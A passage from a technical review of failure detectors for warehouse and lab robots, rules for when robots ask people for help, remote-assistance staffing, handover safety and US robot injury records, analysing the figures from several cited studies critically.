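*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking a robot's behaviour, including human judgement and fixed rules. It finds that checks that use few resources and run early and often tend to reveal less about whether the robot is doing its task. A person's judgement comes closest to what the task requires, but nobody can watch every pick. A policy's own uncertainty is very easy to measure, but it describes the policy and is only indirectly related to the tote. Fixed rules can be both easy to run and reliable within their limits. For example, a rule that fully closed fingers hold nothing works well if the measurement is accurate, but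 it does not check for loose film.

The survey's conclusion comes from comparing papers that used different robots and tasks, so the trade-off may not hold for every pair of detectors. Still, the trade-off explains why a site might use several detectors, such as a fast classifier that slows the arm and a slower model that then analyses the scene.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the robot stops. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past runs.

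Suppose a site has 99 successful runs that the developers didn't use for training. For each run, an engineer notes the highest score the detector produced, then sorts the 99 values. The alarm goes off whenever the score in a new run exceeds the 95th smallest value.

If the next successful run resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places trigger an alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. In 400 successful picks, that means up to about 20 false alarms on average. In general, for n past runs and an allowed false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest value, with

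$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have collected. With any one set, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 10%, so an unlucky site might get 40 false alarms instead of 20. Collecting more past runs narrows this range.

A 5% limit requires at least 19 runs, because with fewer, k is larger than n. Robot experiments often have few runs beyond this minimum. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, had 20 successful runs for calibration in two of their three real-robot tasks. Their main method uses about 30% of these to estimate how the scores normally progress, which leaves 14 to set the threshold. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the 14 values allows a false-alarm rate of up to 1 in 15, or 6.7%. Liu and colleagues don't claim a strict guarantee and instead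 count false alarms on separate runs.

**Thresholds that change during a run.** Scores often rise at difficult moments, such as when the gripper touches the tote, even if all goes well. Both Park and colleagues and Liu and colleagues therefore use thresholds that vary over time:

$$\zeta_t=\mu_t+h\,\sigma_t$$

Here μ<sub>t</sub> is the average score of successful runs at time t, and σ<sub>t</sub> measures how widely those scores spread. For each remaining run, the software finds the largest excess over μ<sub>t</sub>, in units of σ<sub>t</sub>, and sets h from the ranking of these values. Setting a separate 5% limit at each moment would cause far too many alarms. With 20 independent checks, 64% of good runs would trigger at least one alarm.

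The 5% limit on false alarms is calculated using only successful runs, so it cannot be used to predict how many failures the detector will miss. A program that produced one random number per run would meet the limit but catch only about 5% of failures.

Combining detectors also weakens the limit on false alarms. If either of two detectors can stop the robot and each has a 5% limit, the combined false alarm rate can be as high as 10%, or 40 false alarms in 400 successful picks. This bound holds even if the detectors aren't independent.

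**When conditions change.** The guarantee requires old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same pool and their order carries no information. A batch of badly wrapped pallets breaks this assumption. If reflections from the film raise every run's score, half of the successful picks might exceed the old threshold, causing 200 false alarms in 400 successful picks instead of 20. If the film lowers the scores, the detector may raise hardly any false alarms but will miss more failures.

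The site needs the detector for unusual conditions, but the guarantee no longer applies in them. Wan and colleagues describe robust versions of conformal prediction that allow for some change in conditions, but someone has to decide in advance how much change to allow, and nobody can know that for a situation they haven't thought of.

Using the detector to choose movements can also break the assumption. In simulation, Park and colleagues had a robot sample several movements and carry out the one with the lowest failure score, which raised its success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%. The scores are then low partly because of the selection, so a site that did this would have to set the threshold again.

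### Finding the moment of failure

Developers can record whether a run failed much more easily than when it began to fail. Suppose an arm picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl. If the developers label every moment of the run as a failure, the classifier learns to treat the good grasp as a failure too.

Hide-and-Seek, Park and colleagues' detector, needs only the outcome of each run. During training, the highest score in a failed run has to exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin. The software also finds the sharpest jump in score within each failed run, treats it as the onset of the failure, and pushes the average score after the jump above the average before it. For OpenVLA, the average jump came within 2% of a run's length of the onset that another AI model had marked on the videos. Four researchers checked 76 of those marks and agreed with about 91%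 of them.

The researchers trained Hide-and-Seek on some tasks and held out others for testing. The simulated tests used LIBERO and a similar set of tasks called VLABench, and the real-world tests used a single robot arm with cubes, toy food and dishes. Nobody disturbed the real robot, so its failures came from the policy itself. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Policy and tasks | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
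|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, real kitchen objects | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The real-robot results are impressive, but each figure for new tasks comes from 40 runs of a single task. Balanced accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed failures from false alarms. A score of 0.83 could mean that a detector catches 83% of failures and interrupts 17% of good runs, or that it catches 66% and interrupts none. The scores are averaged over thresholds with nominal false-alarm limits of 15, 20 and 25%. In 400 successful picks, those limits would allow 60 to 100 false alarms, far too many for a working site.

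On average, the alarms came slightly before the failure began. With OpenVLA, the lead was 4.2% of the run on familiar tasks and 1.9% on new ones, or 0.4 seconds in a 20-second run. On new tasks, the version of SAFE that came second on accuracy raised its alarms after the failure began, with an average delay of 27% of the run, or more than five seconds in a run of that length. These averages include only the failures that each detector caught.

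Park and colleagues also compared Hide-and-Seek with a vision-language model. Hide-and-Seek scored 0.84 and took a thousandth of a second per check, while the vision-language model scored 0.71 and took 2.3 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair, because the vision-language model had no special training on robot failures. It also checked many frames of each run, and one false alarm was enough to mark a good run as a failure.

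### Predicting the result of a movement

Liu and colleagues' system, ReAP, combines two detectors. One uses the current camera images to estimate risk. The other predicts the image features that would follow from the policy's proposed movement, usually ten control steps ahead, and scores them in the same way as the current ones. The system raises an alarm if either detector does.

The second detector does use the proposed movement. When the researchers replaced that movement with one from another run of the same task, balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The detector was slightly less accurate when it looked 20 or 30 steps ahead than when it looked ten steps ahead.

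The main tests were run in simulation. With π0 on LIBERO, 60 of the 150 test runs failed. The false alarms in the next table were calculated from each detector's balanced accuracy and the number of failures it caught, averaged over limits from 5 to 25%. A positive lead means the alarm came before the failure began.

| Detector | Failures caught, of 60 | False alarms, of 90 good runs | Average lead, as a share of the run |
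|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's disagreement measure | 56 | 71 | 7.6% |
| FAIL-Detect's distance measure | 51 | 11 | −9.7% |
| SAFE | 51 | 9 | −1.9% |
| ReAP | 47 | 4 | 4.5% |

The disagreement measure caught the most failures, but only because it raised an alarm in most runs. ReAP missed a few more failures than the distance measure and SAFE, but it raised alarms earlier and gave fewer false ones. Failed runs lasted the full 535 frames, so ReAP's average lead was about 24 frames, or 1.2 seconds at 20 frames per second. This lead is approximate because an AI model estimated when each failure began.

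Detection time matters especially in this benchmark because a failed run continues until its time limit. A plain timer would therefore detect every failure with no false alarms, but too late to help.

With OpenVLA, ReAP caught 61 of 75 failures and raised about 20 false alarms in 75 successful runs. That 27% false-alarm rate is nearly six times the rate with π0, although the nominal limits were the same. A buyer therefore can't assume that a limit chosen for one policy will produce similar results with another.

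The researchers also tried sounding the alarm only if both detectors had triggered. At a limit of 15%, in one of their three repetitions, the results were:

| Policy | Rule | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Either detector | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| OpenVLA | Both detectors | 41 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| π0 | Either detector | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 |
| π0 | Both detectors | 38 of 60 | 1 of 90 |

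The better rule depends on what the alarm does. If it only slows the arm or triggers another picture, a site can tolerate the extra false alarms. If it calls a worker away from her job, requiring both detectors makes more sense.

The researchers also tested ReAP on a real two-armed robot, training a separate detector for each task. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for putting cubes into a container, with 40 test runs per task. The researchers recorded the alarms but didn't let them affect the robot, so they could test the other detectors on the same runs. The experiment therefore didn't test whether stopping the robot at an alarm would have prevented the failures.

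With OpenVLA in simulation, ReAP's balanced accuracy fell to 0.68 on tasks it hadn't trained on, even though the researchers set the thresholds using successful runs of those tasks. Hide-and-Seek scored 0.83, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different runs, tasks and limits. Much of the gap may come from these differences, since one version of SAFE scored 0.78 in the Hide-and-Seek study and 0.65 in the ReAP study.

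### Checking the result of each step

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to check a robot's plan before the robot moves and its work after each step. To check the work, the model compares images from before and after the step with the instruction. Its training set had nearly 31,000 examples, about half of them failures.

Real failures are scarce, so the researchers made most of their failure examples from successful runs. In simulation, they stopped the gripper from closing, moved it to the wrong place or had it pick up the wrong object. With recordings of real robots, they changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the images, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing appeared to have happened. This is a clever way to get many examples, but changing an instruction doesn't produce images of physical failures such as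 a half-slipped tote.

Guardian classified 77 to 86% of the steps correctly on three sets of real images that it hadn't trained on. The lowest figure comes from what is probably the most realistic set, 140 steps that a robot carried out under its own control. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms. In one example, the robot failed to grasp a plate and Guardian classified the grasp as successful.

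Each check takes about 0.7 seconds, or 4.3 seconds if the model writes out its reasoning first. Across all the test sets, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on finished steps from 81% to 83%, which hardly seems worth the extra time for most picks.

Pacaud and colleagues also let the verdicts affect a real arm. It put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups, with up to three retries when the checker reported a failure. In half of the runs, people moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one while the robot was working. The totals for the three tasks are:

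| Checker | Undisturbed runs completed | Disturbed runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| General vision-language model | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian, with written reasoning | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that detecting failures can help a real robot finish its job. The general model helped in the disturbed runs, but it made the robot perform worse when nobody interfered, because it was poor at telling success from failure. A site where disturbances are rare could therefore lose more from such a checker than it gains.

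### From the tabletop to the aisle

The robots in these experiments failed often, and when half of all runs fail, most alarms from a decent detector are right. A warehouse arm might fail in only one pick out of a hundred. In 1,000 picks, a detector that performed as well as ReAP did with π0 in the test at a 15% limit would catch eight or nine of the ten failures and raise about 33 false alarms, so four out of five alarms would be false. With the figures for OpenVLA, the detector would catch eight failures and raise about 277 false alarms, and workers would soon ignore the alarms or switch the detector off.

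These studies count a run as a failure only if the robot doesn't complete its task. If an arm puts the tote on the shelf but brushes a picker's sleeve on the way, the run counts as a success, and the detector is trained to treat it as one. Wan and colleagues point out that simulators' automatic checks often cover only the final state. For a detector to catch dangerous behaviour, developers would have to label close passes and contact with people as failures, even when the robot completes the task.

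The scenes are also simpler than a floor shared with people. The real-robot tests took place at tabletops with a few objects. People interfered in the Guardian tests by moving things, but the study didn't measure how close the arm came to the people. If a picker reaches into the scene, the score may be high because she is unfamiliar, because she hides the tote, or because the robot is about to fail, and an engineer can't tell which from the score alone.

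An alarm may also come too late for the robot to brake. The arm in the separation example moves at 1 m/s and needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop. If a vision-language model takes 2.3 seconds to answer, the arm can travel 2.3 m before it begins to react. ReAP's prediction looks ten steps ahead, or half a second at 20 steps per second. The policy and the prediction together take about 0.08 seconds. Subtracting that and the arm's 0.4 seconds leaves about 0.02 seconds, which a slow network link could easily use up. An average lead of a second or so doesn't help with the failures where the alarm comes late. The safety layer must therefore still protect people, while the detector can prevent damage and wasted time.

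Suppliers also update their robots' policies, and a detector may not work as well with the new version. When Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on OpenVLA's runs and used it with π0, its balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.87 for a detector trained on π0's own runs. When they trained it on π0's runs and used it with OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.77 for one trained on OpenVLA's own runs. A site should at least set the detector's thresholds again after each update.

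A fairly easy way to find out whether a detector works in a particular aisle is to log its alarms for a few weeks without connecting them to the robot. If 1% of picks fail, 10,000 picks would include about 100 failures, enough to estimate a detection rate of 85% to within about 7 percentage points. Engineers could use the successful picks to set new thresholds for the site's own lighting, totes and torn wrap. But somebody would have to check the outcome of each pick independently of the detector, or the failures it missed would be recorded as successes.

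## Requests for human help and remote assistance

A failure detector can stop a robot arm or trigger another attempt, but some problems, such as loose film on a pallet, may need a person to fix them. The robot's task software has to determine when to ask for help, whom to ask and what information to send. Asking too late can leave an aisle blocked, and asking unnecessarily takes people away from other work.

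Whether a robot should try again before asking for help depends on how often another attempt works. If a person solves the problem 60 seconds after the robot asks, first making an extra attempt that takes 20 seconds and works 30% of the time brings the average to 62 seconds (20 + 0.7 × 60), and nobody has to help in three cases out of ten. If the attempt works only 10% of the time, the average rises to 74 seconds. Some problems, such as an item lying where people walk, justify an immediate request.

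### Advice, remote driving and physical help

| Help | Example | Suitable helper | Effect of a poor connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Choose an item or a route, which the robot's software then follows | A remote adviser or a picker nearby | The answer comes late |
| Remote driving | Steer the vehicle or arm directly | A trained operator | The steering comes late, or the operator can't see |
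| Physical help | Pull off the film or pick up an item | Someone on the floor | None, once the helper has the request |

New Equipment Digest's *TWA Reach Trucks Offer Autonomous and Remote Operation Capabilities* (2024) describes a forklift with separate modes for remote assistance and remote operation, as well as autonomous and manual modes. Remote assistance is the better choice when advice is enough, because a late answer only delays the work.

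A remote adviser may also find that someone has to go to the robot. *Robots work. People rule*, a page from Plus One Robotics, a US supplier of vision software for warehouse robots, gives the example of a torn suction cup. The remote worker recognises the damage and contacts maintenance staff.

### What the request should contain

A mobile manipulator that has stopped at torn wrap and needs help should send its position, what it is holding and whether it could restart by itself. It should send current images along with one from before the problem began, because film is easier to recognise when it has moved between images. The helper also needs to know what the robot has tried and which options remain, such as waiting, taking the next aisle or sending someone. A deadline also helps, such as three minutes until the queue behind the robot reaches the cross-aisle. If nobody answers by then, the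 software should pass the request to someone else, and it must not treat the lack of an answer as permission to move.

The wording of a request also matters. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had people read a single request in a browser game and then carry it out, for example by connecting two robot parts or fetching an object. Some helpers had labels or control instructions that others lacked. Those who had them succeeded in 76.2% of trials, compared with 47.9% for those who didn't, even though the people who wrote the requests knew what a helper might be missing.

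In the repair task, uninformed helpers did better when a request described a part's shape and colour as well as naming it. For example, a picker may not know what a lidar is, but she can pull the clear plastic off the black dome at the front. Requests written by language models gave 73.9% and 57.5%, but Ekpo and colleagues collected those results separately, from only 24 requests, so the results don't show that models write better requests. Helpers in the game also couldn't ask questions, whereas a picker with a radio could.

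### A formal rule for asking

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed a rule for robots that plan with a language model. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probability for each answer serves as that option's score.

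As with failure alarms, conformal prediction sets the threshold, here from the scores of the right options in 400 example situations. For a target of 85%, the threshold τ is roughly the score that 85% of those options reached. In a new situation x, the robot keeps every option y whose score s is high enough:

$$C(x)=\{\,y : s(x,y)\geq\tau\,\}$$

If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

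For example, a robot with a threshold of 0.2 might be told to "put the tote on the shelf" when it is facing two shelves. The upper shelf might score 0.48, the lower one 0.40, and every other option less than 0.1. Two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks which shelf to use. If the instruction had named the upper shelf, that option might have scored 0.91 and been the only one to pass.

If new situations resemble those used for calibration and the helper answers correctly, the robot ends up with the right plan at least 85% of the time. For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate with the lowest score among the correct steps, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

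In the main hardware test, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were given in the instructions. The target was 75%, and each of the two asking rules had 50 trials. The simpler rule in the table adds options in order of score until their combined score passes a set level.

| Rule | Right plans | Tasks completed | Steps with a request | Trials with a request |
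|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Ren and colleagues | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the robot's success rate, and the new rule achieved about the same result as the simpler one with fewer requests. But the robot still asked for help in 92% of trials. The researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a warehouse order that names the item and the shelf should lead to fewer requests.

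The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution. In a second test, with a mobile manipulator in an office kitchen and a target of 85%, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. The rule also relies on an accurate description of the scene. If the vision system classifies film as free space, "drive on" may be the only option that passes, and the robot won't ask for help.

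### Extensions and challenges

Much of the later work aims to reduce the number of requests. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) points out that poorly chosen scores leave too many options in the set, so the robot asks too often. Its software estimates what the person might want, then how well each behaviour fits. *CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps the original rule but trains the language model further so that a single option passes more often.

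The rule fits a vision-language-action model (VLA) less well, because a VLA produces a stream of small movements rather than a few plans in words. *INSIGHT* (2025) instead trains a network to use changes in a VLA's uncertainty over time to recognise when the VLA needs help. The paper treats conformal prediction as a useful baseline but calls for methods designed for behaviour that extends over time.

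In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) use task failures to set the threshold at which a robot asks an expert for help. A predictor estimates how far the vision-language-action model's next movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks whenever the estimate exceeds the threshold. The researchers run complete tasks at many candidate thresholds and count the failures. If they tested only one threshold, for example, they could allow at most 13 failures in 100 runs to show with 95% confidence that it keeps the failure rate below 20%. The test is stricter when there are several candidates. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one with the fewest requests for help.

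The method met its success target in 11 of 12 simulated settings. With one vision-language-action model (VLA), the average success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking for help equally often but at random moments gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right moments. But the robot asked for help at 49% of its decision points, and the expert that answered was another trained policy, which responded immediately. On the longest tasks, the robot asked at 66% of decision points and still failed more than half of the time. No person could answer that often and look after other robots too. Setting the threshold for asking also requires new test runs each time the robot adds corrections to its memory.

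Under all these rules, the robot asks for help when its software is unsure or likely to go wrong, even if a person couldn't do any better. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an alert system to consider both how well the robot would progress alone and how much help would improve its progress. Twenty people each did three ten-minute sessions in which they supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor area while they checked images of objects it had found. The fixed thresholds triggered an alert when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

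| Measure | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14 s | 11 s |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score, out of 100 | 52 | 44 | 39 |

With the learned alerts, the robot interrupted people less and explored more. The difference in recovery time could be due to chance. The results are good evidence that a robot shouldn't call someone every time it stalls, although most participants were novices and the robot was exploring rather than delivering totes.

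### How many helpers a site needs

If 100 robots each send three requests an hour and each request takes one minute to handle, they create 300 minutes of work an hour, enough to fully occupy five people. If each person is to be busy at most 80% of the time, the site needs seven people (5 / 0.8 = 6.25, rounded up).

The spare time is necessary because requests don't arrive evenly. For randomly timed requests of varying length, call centres use the Erlang C formula. With a workload of a people and c people on duty, the probability that a request has to wait is

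$$P_w=\frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

The average wait is P<sub>w</sub>/(c − a) times the average length of a request. In this example a is 5.

| People on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait | Waits over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing | Nearly all |
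| 6 | 83% | 59% | 35 s | 22% |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 10 s | 4% |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 3 s | 1% |

**False alarms.** If only 47% of alerts were useful, as with the fixed thresholds in the Spot study, 300 useful requests would come with about 340 useless ones. At 20 seconds each, the useless ones would add 113 minutes of work, and the site would need nine people instead of seven. It would need eight with the study's learned alerts, 63% of which were useful. Some of the unsuccessful alerts in the study may have flagged real problems that the person ignored or couldn't solve, and those could take longer than 20 seconds.

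**Requests with a common cause.** The formula assumes that robots get stuck independently. If low sun dazzles 20 robots at once, a team of seven that already has enough work for five needs about ten minutes to clear the backlog. The order in which the team helps the robots then matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a study of software agents that share one person's attention, notes that she should answer the most important question first if all the questions need her and take equally long. The team should therefore help a vehicle with a queue behind it before one in a parking bay. In the study's model, an agent can also find the answer itself after asking. Likewise, a robot should withdraw its request if the film blows aside.

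Physical help takes longer than remote help. If one request in ten also needs someone to walk over, and each trip takes five minutes, that adds 150 minutes of work an hour. The site would need four more people on the floor to keep each of them busy less than 80% of the time, though pickers already nearby might do some of this work.

### Remote assistance in warehouses

Plus One Robotics sells remote help as a day-and-night service, according to Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*. When the software's confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks a remote worker for help over the cloud, according to Logistics Matters' *Supervised autonomy*. The company calls these workers crew chiefs. In a simple example from its *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a crew chief gets a picture of an empty blue tote and clicks "Empty", and the robot moves on to the next tote.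 Customers include FedEx, DHL and Geodis, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025).

The crew chief's account gives a ratio of 20 or more robots per person, while Plus One Robotics' *Full Circle, from Order-Filling to Filling POs* gives 10 or more. Both are the company's own figures, and they are plausible if each request can be answered with one click. If each answer takes ten seconds, 20 robots can each request help 14 times an hour and keep one person busy just under 80% of the time. If each takes a minute, the same workload allows each robot only about two requests an hour.

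The company also claims over 99% pick accuracy in RoboticsTomorrow's *Plus One Robotics Reaches 1 Billion Picks* (2024). That figure includes the crew chiefs' help, so it doesn't show how often the robots needed them.

Third Wave Automation, which makes the forklift with the four modes, says one operator can manage several of its trucks at once (Forkliftaction, *Third Wave unveils fleet management system*, 2024). The company told The Robot Report that its software prompts an operator to confirm any low-confidence correction and learns from each case.

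Research projects report fewer robots per person, though their robots are still learning and need more help. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. One drove them remotely, while the other watched from the floor, triggered takeovers and put objects back in place. In a 14-minute session with Recova, the repair-learning system from the regrasping experiments, Liu and colleagues found that people controlled the robots for 11% of the four stations' combined time. That is about six minutes, so if one person did it all, she was controlling a robot for 44% of the session.

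### Taking over from the software

A person who takes over has to notice the alert, work out what is wrong and act. Participants in the Spot study found it hard to divide their attention between the robot and the images, and said alerts helped most when they were busy with the images. In *Attune*, Zhou (2026) tracked the gaze of people watching several robots and found that their patterns varied, so one screen layout or alert style may not suit everyone.

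Even when help comes immediately, poor advice slows a robot's recovery. Jiang and colleagues also tested their alerts in simulation, with helpers who answered at once and gave the kind of guidance that real experts or novices had given. With learned alerts, the robot took an average of 29 seconds to recover with expert guidance and 41 seconds with a novice's. With fixed thresholds, it took 71 and 101 seconds, respectively.

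In both the simulation and the outdoor study, helpers set points for the robot to drive to, so these times don't apply to direct steering, where delay is a more serious problem. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late, the operator takes one second to react, and her command takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the vehicle, a vehicle moving at 0.5 m/s travels 70 cm before it starts to brake. A remote driver can therefore only supplement the vehicle's own scanner.

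The handover can cause errors because a learned policy often plans several movements ahead. If these stay in the queue, the arm may carry out a movement that the new operator didn't order. In HELP, the robot's computer deletes the queued movements as soon as it receives the takeover signal, and switches to human control only once the operator's virtual-reality link is active. Both steps are sensible for a warehouse too, and the operator's screen should also show whether the gripper is holding anything.

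### While the robot waits, and when the connection fails

A robot may wait much longer than average for help, so it should first reach a safe state, with any raised load lowered and emergency exits clear.

The remote person must not be able to override the safety layer, even if she is certain from the video that the scanner stopped the vehicle only because of loose film. A picker could be crouching behind the film. The remote person can choose another route or send someone to remove the film.

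A robot must never start moving because it has lost its connection, and one that is being driven remotely must stop when the connection is lost. If a robot travelling at 0.5 m/s is due a confirmation signal every 0.1 seconds and brakes after missing three, it travels another 15 cm before braking. Commands also need a time stamp so that the robot can discard, for example, a "forward" command that the network has delayed by five seconds.

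A self-driving vehicle is a different case because its safety layer doesn't need the link. Walton College of Business' *What Autonomous Forklifts Have to Do with Surviving a Contested Battlefield* calls for military forklifts to continue their assigned missions when the link drops. The EU Machinery Regulation rules this out in warehouses for autonomous vehicles that must have a supervisory function, because they may not operate while that function is inactive.

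Standards for robot arms have begun to cover remote controls. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 refers to IEC 62745, a standard on cableless control, and defines "span of control" as the machinery a particular control device acts on. This definition matters when one console serves 20 robots, because the operator could start the wrong one.

Local control should have priority, because the person next to the robot is the one it could injure. When that person switches the robot to local control, the remote console should still be able to stop it but not start or move it. Only someone at the robot should be able to return control to the remote console.

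### Workers who free the robot themselves

Pickers often won't wait for official help, particularly if the robot is blocking their aisle. Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing* describes a clothing retailer whose staff used to shut robots down to correct packages by hand. The repeated stops and starts took time, and the retailer brought in Plus One's remote helpers. Shutting the robot down first was still the safe thing to do, because people have been hurt while freeing machines that could still move.

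A picker might pull off the torn wrap without touching any control. A vehicle with automatic restart could then drive off while she is still gathering the plastic beside its wheels. A remote operator who sees a clear aisle on the video could put her in the same danger by pressing start.

A request for physical help should block automatic and remote restarts until someone at the robot confirms that everyone is clear. If the remote operator sees a worker approach, she should stop giving commands and speak to the worker, ideally through a loudspeaker on the robot. The robot's display can show that help is coming and how long it will take, which may persuade some people to wait.

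Sites also need to tell pickers which problems they may fix themselves. Pulling film off a vehicle they have switched to local control may be acceptable after a risk assessment, but only trained staff should reach under a raised arm, and only after isolating the arm from power. If a request disappears before anyone answers it, a worker may have freed the robot on her own, so the site should log these cases and check whether its helpers are taking too long.

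## Injury records and observations from working sites

At least one worker has been killed while freeing a robot that could restart by itself. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes the death of a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a US water bottling company in 2015. A driverless forklift had stopped and sounded its alarm because its sensors had detected something in its path. Investigators believe the man tried to pull away a piece of plastic that had probably torn off a pallet and caught on the forks. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, where the sensors couldn't detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed its job and lowered its forks, crushing him against the vehicle.

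The forklift restarted as its designers intended. The manufacturer's instructions said to trigger the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, and the investigators recommend better training, refresher courses and spot checks. All of these rely on a worker remembering to trigger the emergency stop when the vehicle has already stopped. Requiring a manual restart, or adding a sensor to cover the space under the forks, would have protected him even if he forgot.

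The investigation was part of a programme run with seven states by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research institute. Such investigations can explain how a particular person died, but they are voluntary and cover few cases. To find out how often robots hurt people, researchers have to search much larger and less detailed records.

### Deaths and injuries in official records

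*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. The US census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short descriptions of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "AGV" (automated guided vehicle), then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. In 32 of the 41 deaths, the description mentions direct contact with a robot moving under its own power. The total can also include deaths from other causes, such as a fall from a height while repairing a robot.

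In 2017 NIOSH announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, and Hackaday repeats that number. Layne, who worked at the same institute, found 20 fewer deaths even though he covered two more years. He doesn't discuss the difference. His figure is better to use because he published his keywords and rules, but he believes it is an undercount. For example, his search didn't include "AMR" or "manipulator".

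Layne counted 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Over roughly the same period, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but the worldwide figure doesn't measure how many robots were running in the United States or how many people worked near them.

Serious nonfatal injuries appear in a different set of records. Since 2015, employers covered by federal OSHA have had to report any work-related amputation, inpatient hospitalisation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents with 93 injuries in the reports from 2015 to 2022. They call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual hands and feet, and for measures to prevent finger amputations after contact. A scanner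 that reliably detects a leg-sized test cylinder near the floor may not protect a finger in a gripper.

Minor injuries are far more common. In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) used keywords to search claims handled by Ohio's state workers' compensation insurer. They found 2,399 possible cases, of which 1,076 remained after several people had read each one. About 85% of these involved no more than seven days off work. One led to death benefits, and six permanent disabilities accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

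| Record | What it counts | Total | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne, US, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues, US, 2015–2022 | Accidents with severe injuries | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues, Ohio, 2001–2020 | Insurance claims | 1,076 | 937 | 64 |

In another 75 Ohio claims, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was fixed or mobile. The share of mobile robots ranges from 6% in Ohio to 30% in the severe-injury reports, which are more recent and so may reflect the spread of mobile robots. The Ohio data also include only four claims from transport, warehousing and utilities. Most very large employers in the state insure themselves, so a big warehouse operator could be missing from the data. These shares don't show whether mobile robots are safer than fixed arms, because nobody knows how many hours people spent near each.

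Ohio's robot-related claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible. However, they couldn't calculate rates because they had no reliable employee counts for all employers. Claims would also fall if insured factories employed fewer people or if more large firms insured themselves.

The same study classifies 76% of the claims as involving "collaborative" robots, but this category covers applications such as welding, assembly and material handling. The reviewers could confirm that the robot was uncaged in only 31% of all claims. The 76% figure is therefore not evidence that arms designed to work beside people cause most injuries.

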